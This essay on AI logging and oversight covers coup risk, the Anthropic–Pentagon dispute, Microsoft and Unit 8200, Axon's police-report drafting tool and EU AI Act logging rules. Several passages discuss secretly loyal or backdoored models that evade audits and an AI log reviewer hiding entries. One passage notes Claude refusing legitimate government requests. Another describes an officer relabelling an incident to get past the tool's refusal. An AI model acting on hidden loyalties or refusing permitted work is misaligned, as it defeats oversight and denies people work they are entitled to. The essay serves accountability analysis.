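To reduce these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Logging and internal checks would have to apply to leaders as well as staff. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

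### Objections, and who would read an executive's log

Sceptics can object that a coup requires control of soldiers, buildings and power supplies, which a government could refuse to hand over to AI. This is a good reason to think the danger depends on how far armies and ministries automate. It is a weaker reason to delay safeguards, because once a leader has replaced the staff who might object, they can no longer insist on any.

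Others worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves than about people using AI to seize it, but the two dangers overlap. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use other people to control it. That would make it easier for a model with its own aims to take power.

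Sharing powerful systems more widely could also give more criminals access to them. It conflicts less than it seems to with RAND's advice to limit the number of people who can reach model weights, because a company can let outside parties use a model on its own servers without giving them a copy.

Audits may miss a model's secret loyalty. Suppose the loyalty shows in only one conversation in a million, for example when a particular person's name comes up alongside a request for military plans. An auditor who tests 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Records of the training data and of who changed it would give the auditor a better place to start, but the leaders who could order a secret loyalty may also control those records.

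The same difficulty affects a log of the chief executive's own use. The company's security team can read it, but the team works for the chief executive. A board may be independent, or it may consist of the executive's allies. A government agency is harder for a company to intimidate, but heads of state might also attempt a coup. An outside evaluator usually needs the company's permission to be there.

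Since none of these readers is safe alone, it would be better to send copies of the log to several, preferably with different interests. A chief executive would then have to win over the board, the evaluator and the regulator to hide an entry. Sharing the log would sacrifice some confidentiality, because an executive's conversations with a model will include trade secrets and personnel matters. The company could limit the shared copies to high-risk actions, such as changing a model's training goals or switching off its safeguards, and leave out ordinary correspondence.

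A company might prefer an AI model to review the log, since a model wouldn't get tired or worry about losing its job. But if that model was secretly loyal to the executive, it could ignore the entries that mattered. A model from another developer would be a safer reviewer, for much the same reason that Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy from several suppliers.

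## Military and intelligence customers

A government can keep its records from an AI supplier in ways that no private customer can. It can run the model on a classified network that the supplier's staff can't connect to, and where reading a prompt without authorisation may be a crime. Davidson and colleagues counted heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, so keeping an outside record is especially important for some of the customers best able to avoid it.

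### Reduced monitoring in Azure Government

Azure Government is a separate Microsoft cloud for US federal, state and local agencies and their contractors. It offers OpenAI's models, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that not all abuse-monitoring features are turned on there. The agency is responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit use that breaks Microsoft's terms.

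In Microsoft's commercial cloud, classifiers score harmful text in prompts and outputs. Other software looks for patterns, such as how often a customer's requests trigger the classifiers and how serious those requests are. Commercial customers must register with Microsoft to get modified abuse monitoring, while an agency gets the reduced version by using the government cloud.

Content filters are still on by default, although an agency can apply to change them. But none of the Azure OpenAI features in that cloud keep customer data on disk after a request ends, so Microsoft has no transcripts to review later. Microsoft doesn't specify which monitoring features are off. If pattern detection is one of them, Microsoft could miss the kind of repeated attempts that Anthropic cited as a reason for its 30-day rule.

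Government secrecy can't justify an exemption this broad. A county tax office on Azure Government gets the same reduced monitoring as a federal security agency, but few of its prompts are secret, and it is much less likely to have staff who can build a system for detecting misuse.

### How Microsoft acted without reading its customer's data

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Guardian investigated the story with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). According to Amnesty International's summary of the findings, the unit's system collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

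In May 2025, after an earlier review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. The Guardian's report concerned Microsoft's own servers, where the company could have checked how its software was used but had promised not to.

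Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, and its president, Brad Smith, told staff the result on 25 September. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* said that Microsoft had never accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content. The reviewers instead read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's Azure storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

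Business records don't show what anyone said on the phone, but a customer can hardly hide a large archive from the company that bills for storing it. At the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits a second, a million hours of uncompressed audio takes up about 29 terabytes. An archive of films or satellite images could produce the same bill, though, so the storage figures were useful mainly because the Guardian had already explained what they might mean. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from accessing.

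The customer also could not delete Microsoft's business records. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to a later Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The recordings were probably gone by the time Microsoft cut off the services, seven weeks after the article, but Microsoft's accounts still contained evidence of the storage.

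Microsoft's action may not have ended the surveillance, because intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft also continued to supply other products to the ministry, and its privacy commitments still prevent it from seeing what the ministry does with them. It had reason to examine the ministry's accounts only because people with inside knowledge were willing to talk to reporters.

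### What Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's Claude

Anthropic knew even less about how the US Department of Defense used Claude. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of national-security models that run on other companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), these models handle classified material better than ordinary versions of Claude, which may refuse to work with it. Anthropic filed the brief in one of two lawsuits it brought against the department that year.

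The fullest public account of the arrangement is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter the model or shut it down once the department is using it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department must test and approve.

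After that it relies on a contract. The department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see whether the department was complying.

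This is a much wider exemption than zero data retention, which still lets a supplier's software check requests as they arrive. With Claude Gov, only the customer had a record that could show whether it had broken its promise.

### The dispute over two restrictions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but insisted on keeping the two prohibitions.

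Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans. If he is right, the department could legally carry out mass surveillance, and a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not prevent it.

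The department believed that Anthropic wanted a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic denied seeking any approval role in operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, if a contract allows exceptions, somebody has to grant them, and an officer facing an incoming attack shouldn't have to wait for a company's approval.

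Michael also complained that during a military operation, an Anthropic executive had spoken to one of the department's software suppliers and questioned the use of Claude. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic had no log to consult, so it had few ways to learn about an operation other than talking to the companies involved. The department treated the conversation as evidence of hostility.

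On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a few days later Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

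These laws are meant to stop hostile suppliers from tampering with government systems. The newer one, from 2018, covers the risk that an adversary will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" them. According to Anthropic, Congress had a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecommunications firms in mind. Anthropic knows of no earlier designation under the section that Hegseth used.

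### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He thought Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that Claude might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

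The claims about live control failed in the California case. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The department's better argument is that Anthropic has already shaped a model through training, even if it can't change the model afterwards. A restriction learned in training might appear only when a soldier makes a request that no tester thought of. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

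Anthropic replied that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of arguing about them in public. This is persuasive about Anthropic's motives, but a model can also fail a user because of a restriction its developer added in good faith. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

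None of this shows that it would be dangerous for a supplier to see how the military uses its model. A supplier can read logs without making the model refuse orders. However, a defence ministry has reason to worry that a supplier able to both see what an army is doing and switch off the service has something close to a veto. Microsoft's response to the Guardian was to cut off services once it had evidence of misuse.

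Governments can separate these two powers. The department could let a few supplier employees with security clearances see alerts about possible breaches while running the model on machines the supplier can't switch off. Those employees could challenge a use without being able to stop it. The department would still find this uncomfortable, but because it was being held accountable, not because of the danger of sabotage that Michael described.

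An early legal analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised worrying questions about a vendor's reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under the older law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She also thought the government's conduct did not fit its claim to fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying it.

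The designation under the 2018 law remained in force because only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. On 3 September Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed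 the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

If "shutting down" means that Anthropic could turn the model off, the concern conflicts with the evidence in the California case. If the phrase means that Claude might refuse a task because of its training, the concern is reasonable. But other companies' models refuse tasks too, and the government can look for refusals in its own tests and logs.

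The majority left it to the president and Hegseth to weigh the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

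The ruling affects suppliers' incentives, even though the judges were not deciding who should keep or read military AI logs. A supplier can keep its contract if it cannot see how an army uses its model and does not ask, but asking now risks a dispute that could end in a ban.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. It agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said its contract ruled out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

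OpenAI said it would protect these limits partly through how it deployed the models. They would run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field. OpenAI would run its own safety software, including classifiers it could update, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved.

OpenAI says it will operate the monitoring of its cloud deployment itself, which should let it notice some breaches that Anthropic would have missed. Cloud deployment alone does not let a supplier see how a customer uses a model. Claude Gov also ran in the cloud, on partners' platforms, and Anthropic could see nothing of how it was used.

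In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the department's business, so his opinion is not neutral. But there is good reason to doubt that a classifier can enforce these limits. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match 10,000 phone numbers with names and addresses. This could be part of a court-approved investigation or the start of a mass surveillance programme, and the prompt would look the same either way. The classifier would need information about the legal authority for the search and the source of the numbers.

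A cleared OpenAI employee could ask the analyst for that information. If the answer was troubling, the employee could not lawfully share it with colleagues who lacked clearance, and might not be able to tell OpenAI's board. OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract, so outsiders can't check whether its employees may read prompts or what happens when they object. Alerting one cleared employee is better than alerting no one, but it won't restrain the department unless that employee can take the alert to someone with authority over the people involved.

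### The case for keeping suppliers out

Governments have good reasons to keep most of this material from their suppliers. A single month of an army's prompts could reveal its targets, informants and weaknesses, and a supplier with several military customers would hold a collection that foreign spy agencies would want. Security clearances only partly solve this. Anthropic had Top Secret clearances for its facilities and some of its staff, but cleared people are supposed to see only the secrets they need for their work.

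Another reason is responsibility for the use of force. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can face a court martial, and voters can remove the government that appointed the commander. A company's engineer answers to the company, which answers to shareholders and may sell to other governments. Amodei himself wrote that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

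A supplier may also misunderstand what it sees. Military analysts have to ask about bombs, poisons and ways of breaking into computers, so a classifier designed for the public would flag much of their ordinary work. Reviewers who don't know the mission would waste analysts' time or block legitimate work during an emergency.

These are strong reasons not to let a supplier approve operations or read prompts freely. They don't justify hiding a customer's breach of contract from the supplier, or hiding the log from a cleared official whose job is to investigate the department. Defenders of the exemption can reply that such officials already exist.

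### What inspectors and congressional committees receive

The Pentagon has an inspector general, who investigates misconduct and has a legal right to the department's records. Congress has armed services and intelligence committees, and the law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees' members and cleared staff can handle secret material. The inspector general and the committees are better suited than a supplier to read AI logs because they could do so without giving a private company any influence over military operations.

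The power to request a log doesn't guarantee receiving it, though. Neither the law on inspectors general nor the duty to inform the intelligence committees specifically requires the department to hand over AI logs. An inspector who wants them has to know that the system exists and ask before the department deletes the records. Even Microsoft, which had years of relevant accounts, didn't look for this kind of surveillance until a newspaper told it what to look for.

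The Pentagon's inspector general also has limited independence. The secretary of defense can legally stop an investigation that requires access to operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary decides that national security demands it. The inspector general must then report this to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. An inspector general who can lose their job this way may hesitate to request a log that could embarrass the president.

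Congressional committees depend heavily on what the department chooses to tell them, as in the designation of Anthropic. Under the older of the two laws, Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and notify the committees of his reasons. He sent them letters, but Judge Lin found that these did not describe any alternatives the department had considered. Neither did the rest of the record the government gave the court. She called that record "slim", but the lawsuit revealed more about the department's reasoning than its letters to Congress had.

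American overseers also do little for people in other countries. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded could not turn to the Pentagon's inspector general or vote in Israel's parliamentary elections. The EU's AI Act does not help them either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Records that an inspector could use

An inspector could check for the two uses that Anthropic wanted to prohibit without seeing every prompt. For weapons, the log could record when the model recommended a target, who approved it and how long they took. If one officer approved 300 recommendations in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, the inspector would have good reason to ask whether the officer or the model was making the decisions. The log wouldn't need to include the targets' names or locations.

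For surveillance, the log could record how many Americans' data each search covered and the legal authority for the search. If the log listed a warrant for one suspect as the authority for searching two million people's records, the inspector would know which files to open. A unit could enter false warrant information to hide its conduct, so the inspector would also need to check a sample of entries against court records.

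The department should send these entries to the inspector automatically. If it waited for a request, the people under investigation would have time to decide what to keep. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret log so that others could detect later changes.

The supplier could build this logging into the system before deployment, while it still has influence, and have no access to the entries. Claude Gov already comes with a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts and is closed to its supplier. The department could start by sending those scores to its inspector general, along with a count of any prompts the monitor failed to score.

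## Police reports drafted by AI

Police departments are government clients like the Pentagon, but far more people can demand to see their records. A defendant in a US criminal case can normally obtain the police report and much of the evidence behind it. Since 2024, some departments have let AI write the first draft of that report. The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, which also makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Until December 2025, Draft One had no setting to save the AI's draft, so nobody could later compare it with the report the officer signed.

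The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. The report can influence whether a judge detains someone before trial and what plea bargain prosecutors offer.

### From body camera to signed report

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio goes to Axon's servers, where software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer selects the recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes for it to incorporate.

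A variant of ChatGPT writes the drafts, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. It uses the words on the recording but not the video. Where the audio leaves a gap, the draft has a bracketed prompt for the officer to fill in. Fortune (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City sergeant got a draft in eight seconds, while writing a report himself would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes.

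Departments can turn on settings meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering a few paragraphs without checking any facts. Draft One also doesn't draft reports about felonies or arrests unless the department allows it.

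Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that the report accurately represents "my recollection" of events. An officer who pastes the text into another company's records system can copy up to half of it, in small pieces, before having to sign.

| Record | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Body-camera recording | The recording, until the department's rules allow deletion |
| Transcript | A copy alongside the recording |
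| Officer's notes to the software | Only a log entry showing that the officer gave some |
| AI's first draft | The full text, if the department has turned on retention |
| Officer's edits | No separate record |
| Final report | The full text, in the department's records system |
| Usage log | Who requested a draft, from which recordings, and who signed |

If Draft One refuses to write about a felony and the officer relabels the incident as a misdemeanour to get a draft, a supervisor can see both requests in the log. But the log contains none of the text. A department can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, with no recording, in which case none of the material the AI worked from survives.

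### EFF's investigation

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police reports, emails, purchasing documents, software settings and Axon's manuals. EFF concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One "because Axon designed it that way".

The best evidence for this is a video of a panel discussion in which someone asked whether it was possible to see afterwards which parts of a report the AI had suggested. Axon's product manager for generative AI replied that the company did not store the original draft, "and that's by design". He said "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, and that customers would not have to worry about extra copies "floating around".

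Police reports name victims and witnesses, so it is reasonable to avoid extra copies, but a department could store the draft with the report under the same protection. Avoiding disclosure is a much worse reason for not keeping the draft, because it would be disclosed to defence lawyers and judges.

Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version. EFF answered that a word processor has one author, whereas with Draft One, the software writes one version and the officer writes another. EFF is right, because an officer's deleted sentences show only how the officer reached the final wording, while an AI draft shows which statements came from software that didn't witness the incident.

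EFF also found that some departments could not tell which of their reports had involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list these reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida required a disclosure in every report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

In Frederick, Colorado, the police struggled to answer a similar request from a Politico reporter in August 2024. An Axon representative first told them to search each officer's log, then wrote, "We track which reports use Draft One internally so I exported the data." Axon therefore had a better record of the department's AI use than the department did. Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when the investigation came out. Axon has since fixed this particular problem, and the 2026 guide describes a report that lists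 Draft One use across a whole department.

Axon could also learn from the AI drafts, even though its customers could not see them later. Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated the month before EFF's investigation, describes a data programme that departments can join, in which software compares each AI draft with the submitted report. The software removes personal details and keeps a summary of the edits, normally for up to seven years. These summaries could show Axon where its model often goes wrong, but they would not help a defendant because nobody could match a summary to a case.

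EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its claim that Axon's Draft One seems designed "to avoid audits" goes a little too far, because Axon did log each request and signature. But Axon did not save the draft itself, and an Axon manager had publicly explained why.

### A raised fist

A hypothetical case shows why the draft matters in court. A police officer answers a call about an argument in a shop. The officer's camera faces the counter, so it records the voices but not the hands of the customer, Marsh. The signed report includes the sentence "Marsh stepped towards me with his fist raised", and prosecutors charge Marsh with threatening an officer. By the trial, the officer has written 200 other reports and remembers little about the call.

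Draft One had only the audio, which couldn't show a fist. It may have made up the sentence based on the shouting, and the officer may have missed the mistake. Or the officer may have added the sentence while editing, either after seeing the fist or, without seeing one, to justify an arrest. The recording, the report and the log would be the same in all three cases.

A dishonest officer can therefore blame the software for the sentence, and an honest officer can't show that it was their own observation, so the police have good reason to want the first draft too. If the sentence about the fist isn't in that draft, a person added it and will have to defend it. If it is, Marsh's lawyer can ask where the detail came from, since the software couldn't see what happened.

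Even then, the draft may not show who came up with the sentence. The officer might have typed "fist raised" into the notes, and Draft One would have worked it into the first draft. Axon's software doesn't store those notes, so the AI would wrongly appear to have invented the sentence. Keeping the notes as well would solve this, and they take up very little space.

Authorship still matters after an officer signs a report, because a court has to decide how much a witness remembers. The signature makes the officer responsible for every word, which is enough for discipline but doesn't settle that question. The Oklahoma City sergeant's draft mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had said aloud but the sergeant didn't remember hearing. He called the report "100% accurate", and it may have been. But if he signed Axon's standard statement, he would be presenting another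 officer's remark as his own recollection.

### California's and Utah's laws

California passed SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police departments to do the following when an officer uses AI to write a report:

- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true.
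- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The department must keep an audit trail for the same period, showing who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

The law also bars the supplier from sharing or selling the department's information, or using it except to serve the department's purposes or comply with a court order. But the supplier may access the information for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement". That exception is wide enough to cover much of what Axon does with its comparisons of drafts and reports.

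The February version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required departments to keep every draft, and the software to keep every change and identify who made it. Under the final law, a lawyer can see that a sentence appeared after the first draft but not whether the officer or a supervisor added it. The law also sets no penalty for losing a draft and includes no instructions for judges if one is missing.

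Utah acted earlier but required less. Its law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. Departments must have a policy on generative AI, reports written with it must carry a disclaimer, and the author must certify that the report is accurate. The law does not require departments to keep the draft. In Marsh's case, the lawyer would learn from the disclaimer that AI had helped write the report, but not which sentences it wrote.

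A bill introduced in the Utah Legislature (2026) proposed requiring departments to publish their AI policies and how they use certain settings. This would help outsiders see whether a department requires officers to edit drafts, but not whether an officer edited a particular draft.

### How Axon changed the software

When California passed its law, Covering Companies' *Axon Trades Tasers for Tech in Software and AI Push* (2025) predicted that Axon would have to adapt Draft One or stop offering it there. Axon adapted it, announcing a feature for December 2025 that lets US departments keep the original AI text and download it later.

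Draft One's setting for saving drafts is off by default because, according to Axon, departments should first update their policies and retention schedules. That is sensible for a department with no legal duty to keep drafts. But a California department whose officers use Draft One with the setting off will break the law unless it saves the drafts some other way. There appears to be no public count of departments that have turned the setting on.

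Another setting deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. If a department keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, this setting would delete the draft eight years earlier than California's law allows. Axon's guide tells such departments not to use it. Sealing part of a case can also delete the draft, so a department that wants to keep a copy has to download one first.

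One strong protection against tampering in this feature is that staff can't delete individual drafts by hand. Axon's software removes drafts only when it deletes the evidence or when a department seals or expunges a case. An administrator can turn retention off for future drafts, but the audit trail records the change. This follows NIST's advice to log changes to logging, but the department still holds the trail and decides who reads it.

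Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes software that still uses the drafts, comparing them with a department's final reports to learn its preferred style. The software deletes its working copies within six hours and keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the pairs of drafts and final reports. This is good for privacy, but the software would never form a rule from a mistake that occurs in one report in a hundred.

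### Arguments over keeping drafts

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, opposed SB 524, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025). The association argued that the disclosure would make careful reports look unreliable and give defence lawyers an easy way to attack them. It also feared that departments would treat an honest mistake in keeping drafts as misconduct, and that the rules would cover ordinary tools such as spell-checkers.

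The law covers only systems that write narratives from camera recordings or rework an officer's dictation, so the fear that it would apply to spell-checkers was misplaced. The concern that officers could make honest mistakes is stronger, and is a reason for software to save drafts automatically instead of leaving it to officers.

The association also objected to the cost. The California Legislature's September analysis, *SB 524* (2025), estimated that the total could exceed $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or an average of $250 each at that figure. Even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of police software.

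Defence lawyers will use the drafts to challenge reports, as the police expect. But a draft can also help the officer, for example by showing that the officer corrected all of the AI's mistakes.

Prosecutors have a practical reason to dislike drafts, because they may have to find, read and hand over each one, and failing to do so can endanger a conviction. California reduced this problem by specifying that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to present the draft as the officer's earlier, contradictory account.

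Prosecutors who took a public position mostly wanted more openness. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) lists Prosecutors Alliance Action as a supporter of the final bill and two sheriffs' departments as the only opponents. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, had already suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One.

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports and do no investigation of their own. In a press release from the California Senate, the association's director, Kate Chatfield, said that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The association also claimed that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. EFF had shown that this was wrong about keeping the draft, but Axon's quick change suggests that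 doing so was never technically difficult.

### What is known about accuracy

The public evidence on accuracy is mostly anecdotal. In December 2025, an AI report for police in Heber City, Utah, said that an officer had turned into a frog, an error that would not lead anyone to charge a suspect. The body camera had picked up dialogue from a Disney film, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

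Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. In September 2024 the prosecutors' office announced that it would not accept reports written with AI. The chief deputy prosecutor warned in a memo quoted by EFF (2024) that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review".

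Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) criticised the lack of published test results. The only randomised trial known to California's legislative analysts in July 2025 measured writing time, not accuracy, and found no measurable saving. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the AI tool Draft One after a three-month trial. Other departments are still adopting such tools, including a small but growing number in Michigan, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

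Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on what should happen when a department has lost or never kept an AI draft. After California passed its law, EFF said it was still unclear whether products like Draft One break older laws on keeping public records.

With saved drafts, auditors could measure the software's error rate. Suppose a department produces 3,000 AI drafts, 5% contain a serious factual error, and officers catch 90% of these errors. The department would then have 15 signed reports with a serious error. An auditor who compared 200 random drafts with their recordings would expect to find about ten errors, and could check the final reports to see how many the officers had corrected. Without the drafts, the auditor would have to check about 200 signed reports to expect to find one error, and could not tell whether it came from the software or the officer.

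## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged, and whom it exempts

California's SB 524 covers one kind of police software, while the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets logging rules for a class of AI systems, whether a company or a public body uses them. The Act does not apply to AI that serves only military or national-security purposes, or to much AI research. Police forces also register their systems, but the public can't see the entries.

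The Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. One annex lists uses such as identifying people by their faces at a distance, scoring loan applicants and ranking job candidates. Another covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Most uses of a chatbot are in neither annex. A bank's assistant that summarises a loan agreement needs no log under the Act, but one that scores the borrower's creditworthiness does. Software that only drafts police reports isn't clearly covered.

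### What the log has to contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act mostly leaves the choice of events to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it.

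For remote biometric identification, which includes searching camera footage for known faces, Article 12 sets a minimum:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose a security guard runs 400 searches in a month and gets 12 matches. The minimum log shows when all 400 took place but includes the images for only the 12 matches. Omitting the other images protects the people in them, but an auditor can't tell whether the guard ran those searches to find shoplifters or an ex-partner. The minimum log also doesn't name the person who ran each search, although a provider can choose to record it.

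Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If the system runs on the deployer's machines, the provider may have no logs to keep.

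Six months is short for an investigation. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads about nineteen months after they began, and a wrongly identified suspect may wait more than six months for a trial. A police force should therefore keep its logs for longer, but the Act leaves that decision to the force. Article 12 also has no equivalent of NIST's rule that protects logs from the people who run them.

Regulators can demand logs from a provider if they give reasons. The Act doesn't give the person in the picture that right, although data-protection law may entitle them to a copy of the data about them.

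The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors does not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures come from weak human oversight or confusion over who was supposed to do what. This is a fair criticism of the minimum logging requirements for face recognition, because a verifier's name beside a match doesn't show that the person compared the faces. The legal claim is less certain because Article 12 leaves much of the log's content open.

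### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, law enforcement and border management, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components. Legislators wanted the technical standards that clarify the rules to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

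According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Section 1 determines which systems count as high-risk, so the duty to register them can hardly work until the delay ends.

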